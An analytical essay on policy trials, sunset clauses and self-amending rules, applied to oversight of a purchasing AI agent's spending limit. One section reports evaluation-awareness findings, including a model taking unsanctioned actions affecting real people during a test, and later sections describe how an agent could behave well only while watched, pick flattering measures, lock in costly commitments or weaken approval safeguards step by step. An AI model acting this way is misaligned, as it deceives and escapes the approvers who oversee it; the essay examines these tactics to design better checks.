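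Support for Stockholm's congestion charging trial fell significantly between 2004 and 2005, according to Access Magazine (2016). It reached 54% in the last poll during the trial. *Lessons from the Stockholm congestion charging trial* (Eliasson, 2008) describes an overall change from a large majority against the charges to a small majority in favour. On 17 September the city voted to keep the charges, with 52% in favour according to Access Magazine and 53% according to Corporate Knights, and they returned in 2007.

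About half of the neighbouring municipalities also held referendums, and if their votes are added to the city's, a majority opposed the charges. But *The Stockholm congestion charging system* points out that this combined figure understates support, because most of the municipalities where polls were more favourable held no vote.

Residents may have changed their minds because they learned what the charge did, or because they got used to it. The learning explanation has good support. In *The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006*, Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues found that journey times fell enough for the public to notice, which they regard as pivotal to the change in attitudes. A summary of their study, *The Stockholm Congestion-Charging Trial 2006*, puts the fall in peak delays at a third to a half. It also notes that they served on the trial's own expert committee, so they were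 not fully independent of the trial.

Edinburgh is a rough comparison. Its residents voted on a congestion charge before any of them had paid it, and a clear majority rejected it, according to the environmental group T&E's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*. However, Edinburgh and Stockholm differed in many other ways, and T&E was campaigning for charges.

Other evidence fits habituation better. Corporate Knights reports that support was 66% in 2007 and over 70% in 2013, and by then residents had little left to discover about the charge. People's existing opinions also affected what they noticed. Maria Börjesson, a transport researcher quoted by KTH, a Stockholm university, describes a "feedback loop" in which people who like the charges are more inclined to believe that they work, and the reverse.

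*The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* (Winslott Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues, 2009) reports that almost half of those surveyed said their attitude had changed during the trial, mostly for the better. Newspaper coverage shifted from neutral to positive at the same time, which may also have contributed. The trial's budget of 3.8 billion kronor also paid for more public transport and new car parks, so some people may have been approving of those.

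Learning better explains most of the change in 2006, because the change was fast and the benefit was so visible. The later rise is harder to explain that way. The distinction between learning and habituation matters to the purchasing approvers because habituation would help a bad rule as much as a good one. After three months without signing for a $5,000 order, they may just have stopped missing the task. They should therefore judge the trial more by the measures they chose before it began than by how comfortable they now feel.

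### An agent that knows it is on trial

Drivers in Stockholm had little reason to drive differently to influence the referendum, but a purchasing agent may have a strong reason to behave well during a trial, because its conduct determines whether it keeps the higher limit. It could use only well-known suppliers for ninety days and take more risks from day 91. It would know the company was watching, because the company would have announced the dates.

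Evidence from 2026 shows that advanced models often consider whether they are in a test, and that they can be badly wrong about it. In a cybersecurity test in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and gave it access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

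*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test. The cause matters to a company running a trial because an improvement from training should last after the trial, while one that depends on being watched may not.

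AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on AISI's findings, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic examined a model's internal activity during automated audits to see whether such awareness affected its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) quotes the finding that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema notes that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, so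 the figure doesn't show whether the model acted better or worse because of it.

These tests were mostly short tasks in artificial settings, and none was a trial of a rule, but they still weaken the case for trusting a clean trial, meaning one in which no misuse is seen. Suppose the approvers think there is a 30% chance that the agent would misuse a higher limit. If such an agent would show misuse in four trials out of five, a clean trial lowers that chance to about 8%. If it can restrain itself in nine trials out of ten, the chance falls only to about 28%.

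The company should not excuse an agent's misconduct during a trial just because the agent thought the situation was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The company can also have auditors check a random 10% of orders during the trial and for a year afterwards, so that the agent gains little by postponing any misconduct until day 91. This helps only if the company can still withdraw the higher limit during that year.

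### Choosing what the trial will show

An agent that can choose the conditions of a trial can get a favourable result without changing its behaviour. It might suggest a quiet quarter, when every order gets careful attention, or start with suppliers that have never caused trouble. It might measure success by delivery times, which improve at once, and end the trial before the annual audit. Each choice would be easy to defend. It is sensible, for example, to start with reliable suppliers.

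An agent can make a trial look especially misleading by choosing the measure after seeing the results. Suppose the new limit has no effect, and the agent tracks ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an impressive improvement by luck. There is about a 40% chance that at least one will show such an improvement, and the agent can report that one. The agent could gain a similar advantage by extending a disappointing trial until the figures improve.

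The proposer can also choose which version of the rule to try. Callander and Hummel (2014), in *Preemptive Policy Experimentation*, analyse an office-holder who will soon hand over to someone with different aims. The office-holder is content with the present policy and would not normally experiment. But the successor will want to change it, so the office-holder tries a modest change first to influence what the successor does.

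Their model represents policy as a line. Everyone knows the result of the present policy, but results become less predictable the further a policy lies from anything people have tried. A successor who wants a different result has to weigh getting closer to it against the risk of an unfamiliar policy. A proof in Callander and Hummel (2014), in *Supplement to “Preemptive Policy Experimentation”*, sets out the successor's best response to a first experiment:

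- If the result is close to what the successor wants, keep the tried policy.
- If it falls somewhat short, go further in the same direction.
- If it goes well past the target, choose something between the old policy and the tried one.
- If it is very bad, return to the old policy.

A result that falls short of the ideal counts as "close", and the successor stops, when the shortfall is no more than *σ*²/2*μ*, where *μ* is the expected change in the result for each step along the line and *σ*² measures how unpredictable that change is. The successor will settle further from the ideal when the effects of policy are less predictable.

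Suppose the company's limit is already 8 and a new finance director wants to cut it to about 4. The agent could propose a trial at 6. If the trial goes smoothly, the director may leave the limit there, because 6 is now familiar and 4 might cause unpredictable delays. The agent would have influenced the decision without hiding or distorting anything. The director could avoid this by choosing which limit to test, or by testing several at once.

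### Trials that are hard to end

A trial also changes the situation it is meant to study. The economist Scott Wallsten, in the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End*, argues that an experiment gains supporters within months, as people invest and build routines around the new policy. Useful data take much longer to arrive, and by then the debate is about who would lose if the policy ended.

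His main example is a band of radio spectrum that the US communications regulator opened to commercial users alongside the military and other government users. The regulator's commissioners called the scheme an experiment, which made it acceptable to both cable companies and mobile carriers, who wanted different licence terms. In 2018 the regulator lengthened the licences and enlarged the areas they covered. More than ten years after the scheme began, the cable companies and carriers still couldn't agree on how to measure success, and companies that had invested were warning against any change in the rules.

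Wallsten acknowledges that he chose an unusually clear example of the problem, so it provides little evidence of how common the problem is. Some experiments do end. Texas closed a health-care programme at the end of 2025 by moving its members to other plans. The US patent office let a pilot programme expire in December 2024, though only after extending it repeatedly since 2013.

In the formula for the value of a trial, these commitments increase *c*, the cost of reversal. If a bad rule has 21 months left and does $10,000 of harm a month, ending it saves $210,000. But if the agent spends the first week of the trial signing 18-month contracts that would cost $250,000 to cancel, keeping the rule is cheaper than ending it, even after the trial has shown that it is bad. The company can prevent this by forbidding the agent to make any commitment under the new limit that outlasts the trial.

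### Testing a change on a copy

Software agents can test a change on a copy of the system, which Stockholm could not do. Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, built teams of agents that can revise their roles, their instructions and team-wide rules. Before a revision becomes permanent, the old team and the revised team each attempt the same 20 problems, which the researchers do not use for training or final testing.

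The system cancels a revision only if the revised team does clearly worse. If the old team solves 10 of the problems, for example, the system keeps the revision unless the revised team solves eight or fewer. Some versions of the system, however, adopt a new document describing an individual agent's skills only if it clearly improves performance.

With so few problems, the choice of standard matters a lot. The table shows how often a revision would survive, assuming the old team solved 10 problems. The stricter standard mirrors the first one and requires at least 12 correct answers.

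| Revised team's true success rate | Keep unless clearly worse | Adopt only if clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 6% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 60% | 94% | 60% |

The lenient standard keeps nearly all the good revisions but also 40% of the harmful ones. Hwang and colleagues prefer it for team changes because they want to leave everything except clear harm to the team's judgement. That is reasonable in an experiment where a bad revision causes a few wrong answers. The stricter standard is usually safer for a spending limit, where a bad rule costs more than a good one saves.

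The test counts only solved problems, so a revision that gave one agent control over the rest would pass as long as the score didn't drop. In one version of the experiment, the agent with the best score becomes chair after the test, so the test doesn't cover that change. The purchasing company could still use a copy to discard obviously faulty rules, then try the remaining ones with a few agents before applying them to everyone.

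### A trial that a rule can fail

Before the trial, the approvers can write down what they will count, where the figures will come from and which result will end the rule, so that the agent cannot choose a flattering measure afterwards. An agent that knows the measures can still manipulate the results. If the approvers count reported frauds, for instance, it could simply report fewer. The figures should come from records that the agent cannot edit.

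Random assignment addresses the problem of choosing a setting for the trial. If the company has 50 purchasing agents, it can give 25 of them, chosen at random, the higher limit and compare them with the other 25 over the same months. A quiet quarter then affects both groups equally. The company could also give different groups limits of $4,000, $6,000 and $8,000, so that the approvers have evidence about more than one new limit. The comparison becomes unreliable if agents with the old limit pass their large orders to agents with the new one, so the company has to block such transfers.

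Rare harms remain hard to detect even with random assignment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in fraudulent orders from 0.5% to 1%, the company would need about 4,700 orders in each group. A small firm might take years to place that many.

An outside evaluator can help if it has enough access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test an AI model only just before release miss problems that arose earlier or that depend on the procedures around the model. It recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit if companies agreed, because it is moving into this kind of work. In a trial, too, an evaluator who can open any order on any day will learn more than one who receives only the agent's closing report.

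The last choice is what happens if nobody acts when the trial ends. Wallsten expects that an experiment will almost certainly continue if ending it requires proof that it failed. If the old limit returns automatically, the agent has to provide evidence for keeping the new rule, and approvers can't make it permanent through inattention. Votes on renewing a rule years later raise further problems, but the old arrangements usually still exist at the end of a short trial.

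Reverting can still strengthen the agent's position if the company has let those arrangements lapse. In the running example, the approver whose ideal limit is 5 will accept at most 8 when the fallback is 2. Suppose the staff who used to sign for larger orders have moved to other jobs, so that returning to the old limit is now as unwelcome to this approver as a limit $1,000 further from the ideal would be. The approver will then accept 9. The company should keep those staff available until the final vote, and should establish in advance that the agent cannot ask for more than the tested limit in that vote.

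## Does automatic expiry return control to the approvers?

The approvers may want an end date even on a rule they fully adopted after it passed its trial. Suppose the purchasing agent's $8,000 limit lapses after three years unless they approve it again. This sunset clause gives them a second vote, but their options may be no better than they were the first time, and can be worse.

### The case for a second decision

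The legal scholar Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that a temporary law and a permanent one differ formally only in what happens if nobody acts. Making a law temporary therefore shifts the work from its opponents, who would otherwise have to repeal it, to its supporters, who have to renew it.

This matters a lot in the purchasing example, where only the agent makes proposals and it will never ask for less than 8. An end date means the agent has to ask again.

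By then the approvers also know more, because they can examine three years of orders, delays and frauds. Gersen concludes that temporary laws are better when the first decision is likely to be wrong, and permanent laws when it is likely to be right. The case for an end date is stronger when the proposer is strategic, because it will have presented the rule as favourably as it could.

The US Constitution limits each grant of money for the army to two years. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1787 that this limit would make Congress "deliberate upon the propriety of keeping a military force on foot" and give the opposition a regular chance to alert the public. In the first Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that if a tax law had no end date, the president or a single chamber could block its repeal. Similarly, if a company requires both a panel and a human ratifier to agree to any change, either one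 can keep a bad permanent rule in force by refusing to repeal it. A temporary rule continues only if both agree to renew it.

Gersen doubts parts of this case. A legislature that would refuse to renew a plainly harmful law could probably repeal it too. Legislators may also pass a law more readily because it is temporary, then examine it less closely at renewal. An approver who would never accept a limit of 8 for good might accept it for "only three years". Kysar (2011) is more critical. In *Lasting legislation*, Kysar argues that sunset clauses harm the political process and lack the benefits their supporters describe. In particular, Kysar disputes that they tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

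Each renewal is also a new chance to trade favours. In Gersen's simplest model, a permanent law that benefits an interest group by *v* each year is worth *v*/(1 − *δ*) to the group, where *δ* is the weight it gives to next year's benefit relative to this year's. If *v* is 10 and *δ* is 0.9, the permanent law is worth 100 and a five-year version is worth about 41. The group should offer legislators less for the shorter law, but they can ask it to pay again at every renewal and may collect more in total. Similarly, an agent whose limit comes up for renewal every year has a reason each year to handle the approvers' own orders first.

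### Romer and Rosenthal's objection

In 1978 Congress was considering a bill that would have required it to review government programmes from zero and reauthorise their spending at least every five years. Most critics worried about the workload, or about leaving national defence and the federal courts without money until Congress finished its review. Romer and Rosenthal suggested that such "sunset legislation" might also strengthen the agencies its supporters wanted to control.

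Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning follows from the agenda-setter model, in which the proposer can obtain more when the fallback, the outcome if the proposal is rejected, is worse. If a programme's money stops unless Congress votes for it, the agency that drafts the renewal can threaten legislators with losing the whole programme. The threat works best for programmes that a majority could not bear to lose, and when overloaded committees have stopped examining requests closely. For important programmes, they thought a fallback budget above zero would control spending better, and Oregon's later "safety net" for school budgets had that effect.

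They acknowledged that this went beyond their formal model. It also assumes that people who want less spending have little chance to influence what the agency proposes. The objection is much weaker where those people can write the renewal themselves.

### Both arguments in the purchase-limit example

An approver with an ideal limit of *v* will accept any limit up to 2*v* − *s*, where *s* is the fallback. The agent originally got a limit of 8 because the median approver's ideal was 5 and the fallback was 2.

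Suppose expiry removes all authority to buy, so the fallback becomes 0. The median approver will now accept 10, and the agent can use the renewal to raise its limit by $2,000. If a renewal needs four votes out of five, the agent gets 8, compared with 6 under a fallback of 2. This illustrates Romer and Rosenthal's objection. The sunset clause has reduced the approvers' control by letting the agent obtain a limit $2,000 higher, even though their preferences have not changed.

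Now suppose three years of experience have made the approvers more cautious, and each one's ideal has fallen by 1. A permanent limit stays at 8, because the agent has no reason to reopen it. If the limit expires and returns to 2, the median approver, whose ideal is now 4, will accept no more than 6. In this case, the sunset clause has the effect we would expect from Gersen's argument.

The table gives the limit that results under simple majority for these and some other cases. The agent writes every proposal.

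| Change in each approver's ideal | No expiry | Expires to 0 | Expires to 2 | Expires to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down by 1 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| None | 8 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Up by 1 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

Under a four-fifths rule each figure would be 2 lower, except that the 4 would stay at 4.

If the approvers' ideals fall by 1, the renewed limit falls by 2, but lowering the fallback by 2 raises the renewed limit by 2. So when the limit drops to 0 on expiry, the harsher fallback exactly offsets the effect of what the approvers have learned.

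In the bottom row, the approvers have grown more relaxed. A permanent limit of 8 is above their median ideal of 6, so the agent can't raise it. If the limit expires, the agent can propose a new one, and it gets 10. If the approvers' ideals are equally likely to rise or fall, a limit that expires to 2 averages 8, the same as a permanent one. The end date lowers the limit on average only if the approvers tend to learn bad news about the rule. That is plausible if the agent oversold the rule, but less so if the approvers have simply got used to not signing for larger orders.

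As with a trial, returning to 2 protects the approvers less if the company has let the old arrangements lapse, which is more likely after three years than after three months.

If the approvers can put their own figure to a vote, they can get the median ideal (4, 5 or 6 in the three rows) whether or not the rule expires. The end date then only guarantees that a vote takes place. This helps busy people, but the fallback and who controls renewal proposals matter more than the date.

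### US states and their sunset reviews

According to Gersen, the first US state adopted a general sunset law in 1976, and about half the states eventually followed. Legislators wanted to get rid of unneeded agencies and regulations. The laws quickly fell out of favour. Agencies had to prepare for the reviews and committees had to conduct them, and the benefits seemed small or uncertain. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wrote in 1982 that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway.

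More recent evidence is more favourable to automatic expiry under some conditions. In a 2025 statistical study by Jones and Quandt, as summarised by the Archbridge Institute, sunset laws that apply to whole agencies were associated with the most consistent gains, though the size and duration of those gains varied considerably between states. Laws that apply to individual rules were associated with gains only where legislators really reviewed the rules and a rule lapsed unless they acted. These associations may not be causal, since states that take reviews seriously may be better run in other ways.

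The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that legislatures use to limit the executive's influence over agencies. This reverses Romer and Rosenthal's prediction because the legislature writes the renewal. An agency that will close without a renewal bill has to accept the conditions that legislators put in the bill. Likewise, if the purchasing approvers draft the renewal and the fallback is 0, the agent faces a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The approvers can offer 5, and the agent would rather have 5 than nothing.

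Texas still uses this kind of review. A commission made up mostly of legislators examines each agency, usually every 12 years, and the agency closes unless the legislature votes to continue it. In 2019 legislators failed to agree on a bill for the board that licenses plumbers. Governor Greg Abbott then kept the board running by executive order, so the lapse moved the decision from the legislature to the executive.

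### Idaho renews 736 chapters at once

The same thing happened in Idaho that spring, on a much larger scale. Every administrative rule in the state expires on 1 July unless the legislature extends it. Legislators traditionally passed a "going-home" bill at the end of each session that extended all the rules for another year (Office of the Governor of Idaho, *Idaho administrative rules republished*, 2019). By 2019 the bill covered 736 chapters and more than 8,000 pages (Boise State Public Radio, *Legislative Inaction Means Idaho Governor Brad Little Can Renew Or Toss Thousands*, 2019).

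At two minutes a page, one legislator would need about 267 hours to read roughly 8,000 pages of rules. Idaho's sunset rule was therefore very strict on paper, but in practice it produced an annual vote on whether to have any administrative rules at all. Such a vote greatly helps a strategic proposer, because a bad rule can be renewed along with the good ones. Suppose a company renews 40 purchasing rules in one vote, and 39 of them are worth 1 each to every approver while the other is worth −10. The whole package is worth 29 to each approver, so they unanimously renew it every year, including the bad rule.

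In 2019 the legislature went home without passing the bill because of a dispute over how rules are approved, not over any particular rule. The journalist Davlin (2019) reports that approval by one chamber was enough to keep a rule, and that the House wanted to require approval by both. The House was trying to give legislators more control, but the resulting deadlock gave Governor Brad Little a great deal of control instead.

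Little told his officials to reissue the necessary rules as temporary ones. A memo from the Idaho Division of Financial Management (2019) listed which chapters to keep in full, which to keep in part, which to let expire and which officials had rewritten. The public could comment on the proposed expiries until 11 June, but Little made the final choice. "I did not ask for this and did not want this," he said, as quoted in the Office of the Governor of Idaho's *Governor Little outlines process to keep administrative rules in effect*.

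On 19 June the state republished 595 chapters, which filled 8,334 pages according to Idaho Education News. There were 141 fewer chapters than before, but the page count had hardly changed, so most of the text probably survived. The lapse prompted officials to look for outdated rules, which years of automatic renewal apparently had not. Legislators could review the reissued rules in 2020, but only after officials had made the first choice of what to keep.

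A company can avoid the bulk vote by giving its rules different end dates and voting on each important one separately. It also has to decide in advance who may act if a renewal fails. If the purchasing agent can issue "temporary" rules to keep orders moving, a deadlock among the approvers would put the agent in the governor's position.

### Surveillance powers and the use of deadlines

Congress has often set end dates for surveillance powers and then extended them. Parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, came up for renewal in late 2005. Congress extended them for three months, then renewed most of them in March 2006.

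Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress created in 2008, has a longer history of this kind. It let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including those with Americans, without a separate court order for each target. Critics want to require a warrant before agencies search the collected material for information about Americans. Earlier renewals lasted more than five years (Marquis, 2025, *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*), but the 2024 renewal was shorter. The Senate narrowly missed its midnight deadline that year, and the law lapsed briefly (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

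The next end date was 20 April 2026. The Trump administration wanted another 18 months, as the Washington Examiner's *Government spy powers will expire if Congress doesn’t act. What to know* (2026) reported. Congress instead passed two short extensions, which moved the date to 12 June. In early June a procedural vote in the Senate failed when seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On 11 June the House voted on an extension to 2 July. The bill needed a two-thirds majority but lost by 198 votes to 218, according to Recording Law's *FISA Section 702 Lapses for the First Time After House Vote* (2026). Section 702 ended the next day.

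The two sides had disagreed about how bad the fallback would be. The government said that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The Brennan Center, in *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*, accused the law's supporters of pressing members of Congress to accept a bill without reforms by falsely warning that surveillance would "go dark". EPIC (2026), a privacy group, blamed the impasse on Republican leaders who would not allow votes on those reforms. On that account, the leaders were acting as agenda setters, controlling what members could vote on before the deadline.

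The Brennan Center and EPIC campaign for a warrant requirement, but they were right about the law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they run out. A court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, so a no vote did not stop it. Oregon's voters once overlooked the state aid that would have continued if they rejected a school budget. Members of Congress, however, had heard that the surveillance would continue, which probably made it easier for them to vote no.

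It was not the only reason. Trump had just chosen Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democratic support for the law collapsed (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). We therefore can't tell from the vote how much the mild fallback contributed.

Before June, reformers had to get an amendment past the leadership, but since the lapse the law's supporters have had to pass a bill. Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. Section 702 was still lapsed on 20 November, although collection could continue until 17 March 2027. After that, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target and will have to show probable cause that it is a foreign power or its agent. Going without a new law will then be much worse for the law's supporters,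 so March is their effective deadline.

Some of them would rather not wait for the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers after winning November's elections. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the law, argued for renewing it before then because "it's going to be a very different 702" afterwards. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Besides avoiding the new Congress, this would force members who opposed the renewal to vote against the whole defence bill to stop it.

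An agent can time a renewal vote in the same way. Suppose the fallback is 2 and the median approver's ideal is 5, but new members joining the panel next month will lower the median to 4. The agent can get 8 approved if the panel votes this month, but only 6 if it votes next month.

The purchasing company can reduce this advantage by fixing the date of the renewal vote when it adopts the rule, say sixty days before expiry. The agent should be allowed only one proposal before that date, and the approvers should be free to amend it. The company can also let orders in progress finish under the old limit. As with the surviving court orders, this makes a no vote less drastic, so a threat of disruption is less convincing.

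Short extensions are more doubtful. They give the approvers time to think, but each one creates another deadline, and a panel that has extended a rule three times may find it natural to do so again. If the approvers need a few more weeks, the limit could continue at a lower level, such as 4, so that the agent doesn't benefit from the delay.

### Permissions and restraints

Section 702 gave government agencies a permission, so its expiry reduced what they were allowed to do. When a rule that restrains people expires, they are allowed to do more. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. Some members proposed making the ban permanent, but Congress let it lapse in 2004, so its opponents never had to win a vote to repeal it.

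A purchasing rule can be written as a permission, such as "The agent may spend up to $8,000 until June," which the agent loses if nobody acts. It can also be written as a restraint, such as "Until June, a person must sign for any order above $8,000." If nobody renews the restraint, the agent can then place an order of any size without a signature. All five approvers would vote to renew the restraint, but if only the agent can make proposals, the agent can let it expire by not proposing a renewal.

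Even when the approvers can propose the renewal themselves, the agent gains from every delay in renewing a rule that restrains it. It might send them forty urgent amendments in the week before the rule expires or, if it keeps their calendar, fail to mention the expiry date. Requiring a supermajority makes this worse. If renewal needs four votes of five, two approvers can end a permission, which is usually safe, but they can also end a restraint that the other three want to keep.

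A company can sort its rules by checking whether the agent could do more after a rule expired without anyone noticing. If so, that rule should not expire automatically.

Restraints can also go out of date, as the fixed constitution did in the public goods experiment, but the company can review them without letting them expire automatically. It can schedule a vote every two years and leave the restraint in force if the vote fails or never takes place. The approvers still get their second decision, and the agent gains nothing if they neglect to vote.

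Many rules contain both a permission and a restraint. Suppose the company raises the limit to 8 and requires monthly audits for the first year. After that year, the audits stop but the higher limit continues. To prevent this, the permission should end no later than the restraint that made it acceptable. An agent that drafts both can easily choose dates that let the permission outlast the restraint, even though each date looks reasonable on its own.

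### AI systems that carry an expiry date

Proposals for AI systems themselves have also begun to include end dates. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) describes a small AI system that serves and answers to one community. The idea comes from work by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of the University of Oxford. They call such a system a Kami, after the Japanese folk idea of a spirit that belongs to a particular place.

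In Stanger's example, a county historical society runs a Kami that answers residents' questions about old deeds, newspapers and recordings. Its charter lasts three years and caps its computing power. The Kami retires unless the society's board votes to renew the charter.

This is the expiry of a permission, and the society loses unusually little if the board refuses to renew it. The archive is permanent, every answer cites the box and folder where its source is kept, and residents' corrections are stored in the archive rather than only in the AI system. The society would lose a convenient way to search its records but keep the records and the corrections. The board can therefore refuse a bad renewal without much fear, which is the protection approvers need according to Romer and Rosenthal's argument.

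Stanger doesn't specify who would draft the renewal or how the board would judge three years of service. A Kami could write a persuasive report on its own usefulness, and the board might have little other evidence. No one has tested the idea yet. The successes Stanger cites in Taiwan concern public deliberation, not AI systems that retire on a set date.

The mild fallback also depends on people keeping their skills. If after three years nobody at the society can find a deed without the Kami, retiring it will look much worse to the board than it did when the charter began. The society could keep those skills in use by closing the Kami for a week each year and having staff answer the questions. This would also give the board some evidence of its own about what the society would lose after a no vote.

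## Can a proposer change the safeguards themselves?

Expiry dates, voting thresholds and the requirement that a person approve each change are also rules, so somebody can propose changing them. If the ordinary procedure covers such proposals, an agent that cannot get its preferred rule past a safeguard can try to weaken the safeguard first. *Constraining Constitutional Change*, by the legal scholars David Landau and Rosalind Dixon, describes the same tactic in national politics, where would-be autocrats have used constitutional procedures to remove checks on their power.

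### Two steps to a higher limit

Suppose the purchasing limit is $2,000, and any change needs votes from four of the five approvers. The highest limit the agent can get approved is $6,000. It instead proposes that "minor" changes should need only one approver's signature, and defines these as changes that correct the wording of an existing rule or update a figure in it. The approvers are tired of voting on order forms, and four of them agree.

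A month later the agent proposes replacing "$2,000" with "$12,000" in the spending rule. The change counts as minor because it updates a figure in an existing rule. The agent takes it to the approver whose ideal limit is $7,000. That approver likes $12,000 no less than $2,000, and signs. Nobody has broken a rule at any point, but the other four approvers would rather have kept the limit at $2,000, and all five would have preferred $6,000 to $12,000.

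Approvers who looked ahead would have refused the first proposal, since each of them prefers 6 over 12. The sequence works only if they judge the new procedure by the cases they have in mind, such as order forms, rather than by the worst case it allows. The agent need not have planned the second step. It might have proposed the shortcut to save everyone time and noticed later what other changes the shortcut would allow.

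### Routes that leave the safeguard's wording alone

A proposer can sometimes weaken a safeguard with a change that doesn't mention it. The philosopher Peter Suber describes a case from New Mexico in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*. One section of the state's 1911 constitution let the legislature propose constitutional amendments at any regular session. Another section forbade changing that procedure except through a special convention.

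In 1964 New Mexico amended a different part of its constitution, without a convention, so that the legislature would meet every year instead of every other year. The amendment also limited sessions in even-numbered years to a short list of subjects that did not include constitutional amendments. The state's attorney general concluded that the 1964 amendment had changed the protected procedure. His successor disagreed, arguing that "regular session" had only ever meant a session in an odd-numbered year. The legislature proposed eight amendments in 1970 anyway, and the successor doubted that a court would strike them down if voters approved them.

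He also advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal the section requiring a convention, because that section protected the amendment procedure but not itself. These opinions are weak legal authority, since they are only advisory and some contradict each other, but they show that much can depend on the meaning of two unprotected words.

The purchasing agent has several routes of this kind:

| Route | Proposal | Effect |
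|---|---|---|
| Definition | Count three days without an objection as approval | Changes pass while approvers are away |
| Emergency power | Let the agent exceed the limit for 30 days in a "supply emergency", which it declares itself | The agent can declare one emergency after another |
| Delegation | Let another agent settle the "details" of approved rules | The size of the limit becomes a detail |
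| Membership | Add two department heads to the panel | If both have an ideal of 7, the agent can get 10 under simple majority instead of 8 |
| Resources | Cut each approver's reading time from four hours a week to one | The panel reads a quarter as much |

Yotam Gafni (2025) argues in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* that ordinary voting rules usually cover budgets, appointments and emergencies, and that whoever controls those can make a stricter higher-level rule ineffective. Emergency procedures, like the one Beanstalk's attacker used, deserve particular suspicion because they exist to bypass the usual checks.

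### Suber's game of changing the rules

The usual procedure for changing rules can be used to change itself, which raises an old puzzle. Suppose the company's only source of valid rules is a rule that four of five approvers must agree, and the approvers use it to lower the requirement to three. The new rule gets its authority from the rule it contradicts. The legal philosopher Alf Ross proposed that an unwritten, unchangeable rule must underlie the written one.

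Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, argues that a rule of change can authorise its own amendment, and that the result is valid because people accept it. He points out that 47 US states have used their amendment procedures to amend those same procedures, and nobody has challenged the results as self-contradictory. Logic therefore doesn't protect a procedure from being used to change itself, so an institution that wants its procedure to be hard to change has to write that into the rules.

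Suber invented a game, Nomic, to illustrate the idea. Players take turns proposing changes to its rules, and everyone votes on each one. *Nomic* sets out 29 starting rules, of which 16 are "immutable" and 13 "mutable". Changing a mutable rule requires a unanimous vote at first. Unless the players amend that requirement, it drops to a simple majority once everyone has had two turns.

Players can change even the immutable rules. They must first vote unanimously to make an immutable rule mutable, which Suber calls transmutation, and can then amend it like any other mutable rule. A proposal to transmute a rule has to say so explicitly, so nobody can do it by implication, as happened in New Mexico. If the two kinds of rule conflict, the immutable one prevails. Suber considers this essential, because making a rule hard to amend achieves little if a simple majority can pass another rule that overrides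 it.

He describes the two levels as "our chosen insurance against our anticipated weak moments", but the starting rules require unanimity among the players without defining "player". Once a simple majority can pass mutable rules, three of five players could try to pass one that stops counting the other two as players, and then transmute whatever they like. A rule against penalties worse than losing might stop them, but the player acting as judge would have to decide whether it applies.

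A player can also win Nomic by getting the others to pass an innocent-looking rule that makes it impossible to tell whether a move is legal. According to Suber's *A Game of Self-Amendment*, real games have included "oppressive coups" and the restoration of popular rule.

### Voting rules that survive a vote

In *Choosing How to Choose* (2000), Salvador Barbera and Matthew Jackson ask which voting rules would last if people could vote to replace them. They call a rule self-stable if no alternative can win enough votes under that rule to replace it. In their model, voters know how likely they are to favour change on future questions, and each prefers the vote threshold that gives them the best chance of getting the outcomes they will want.

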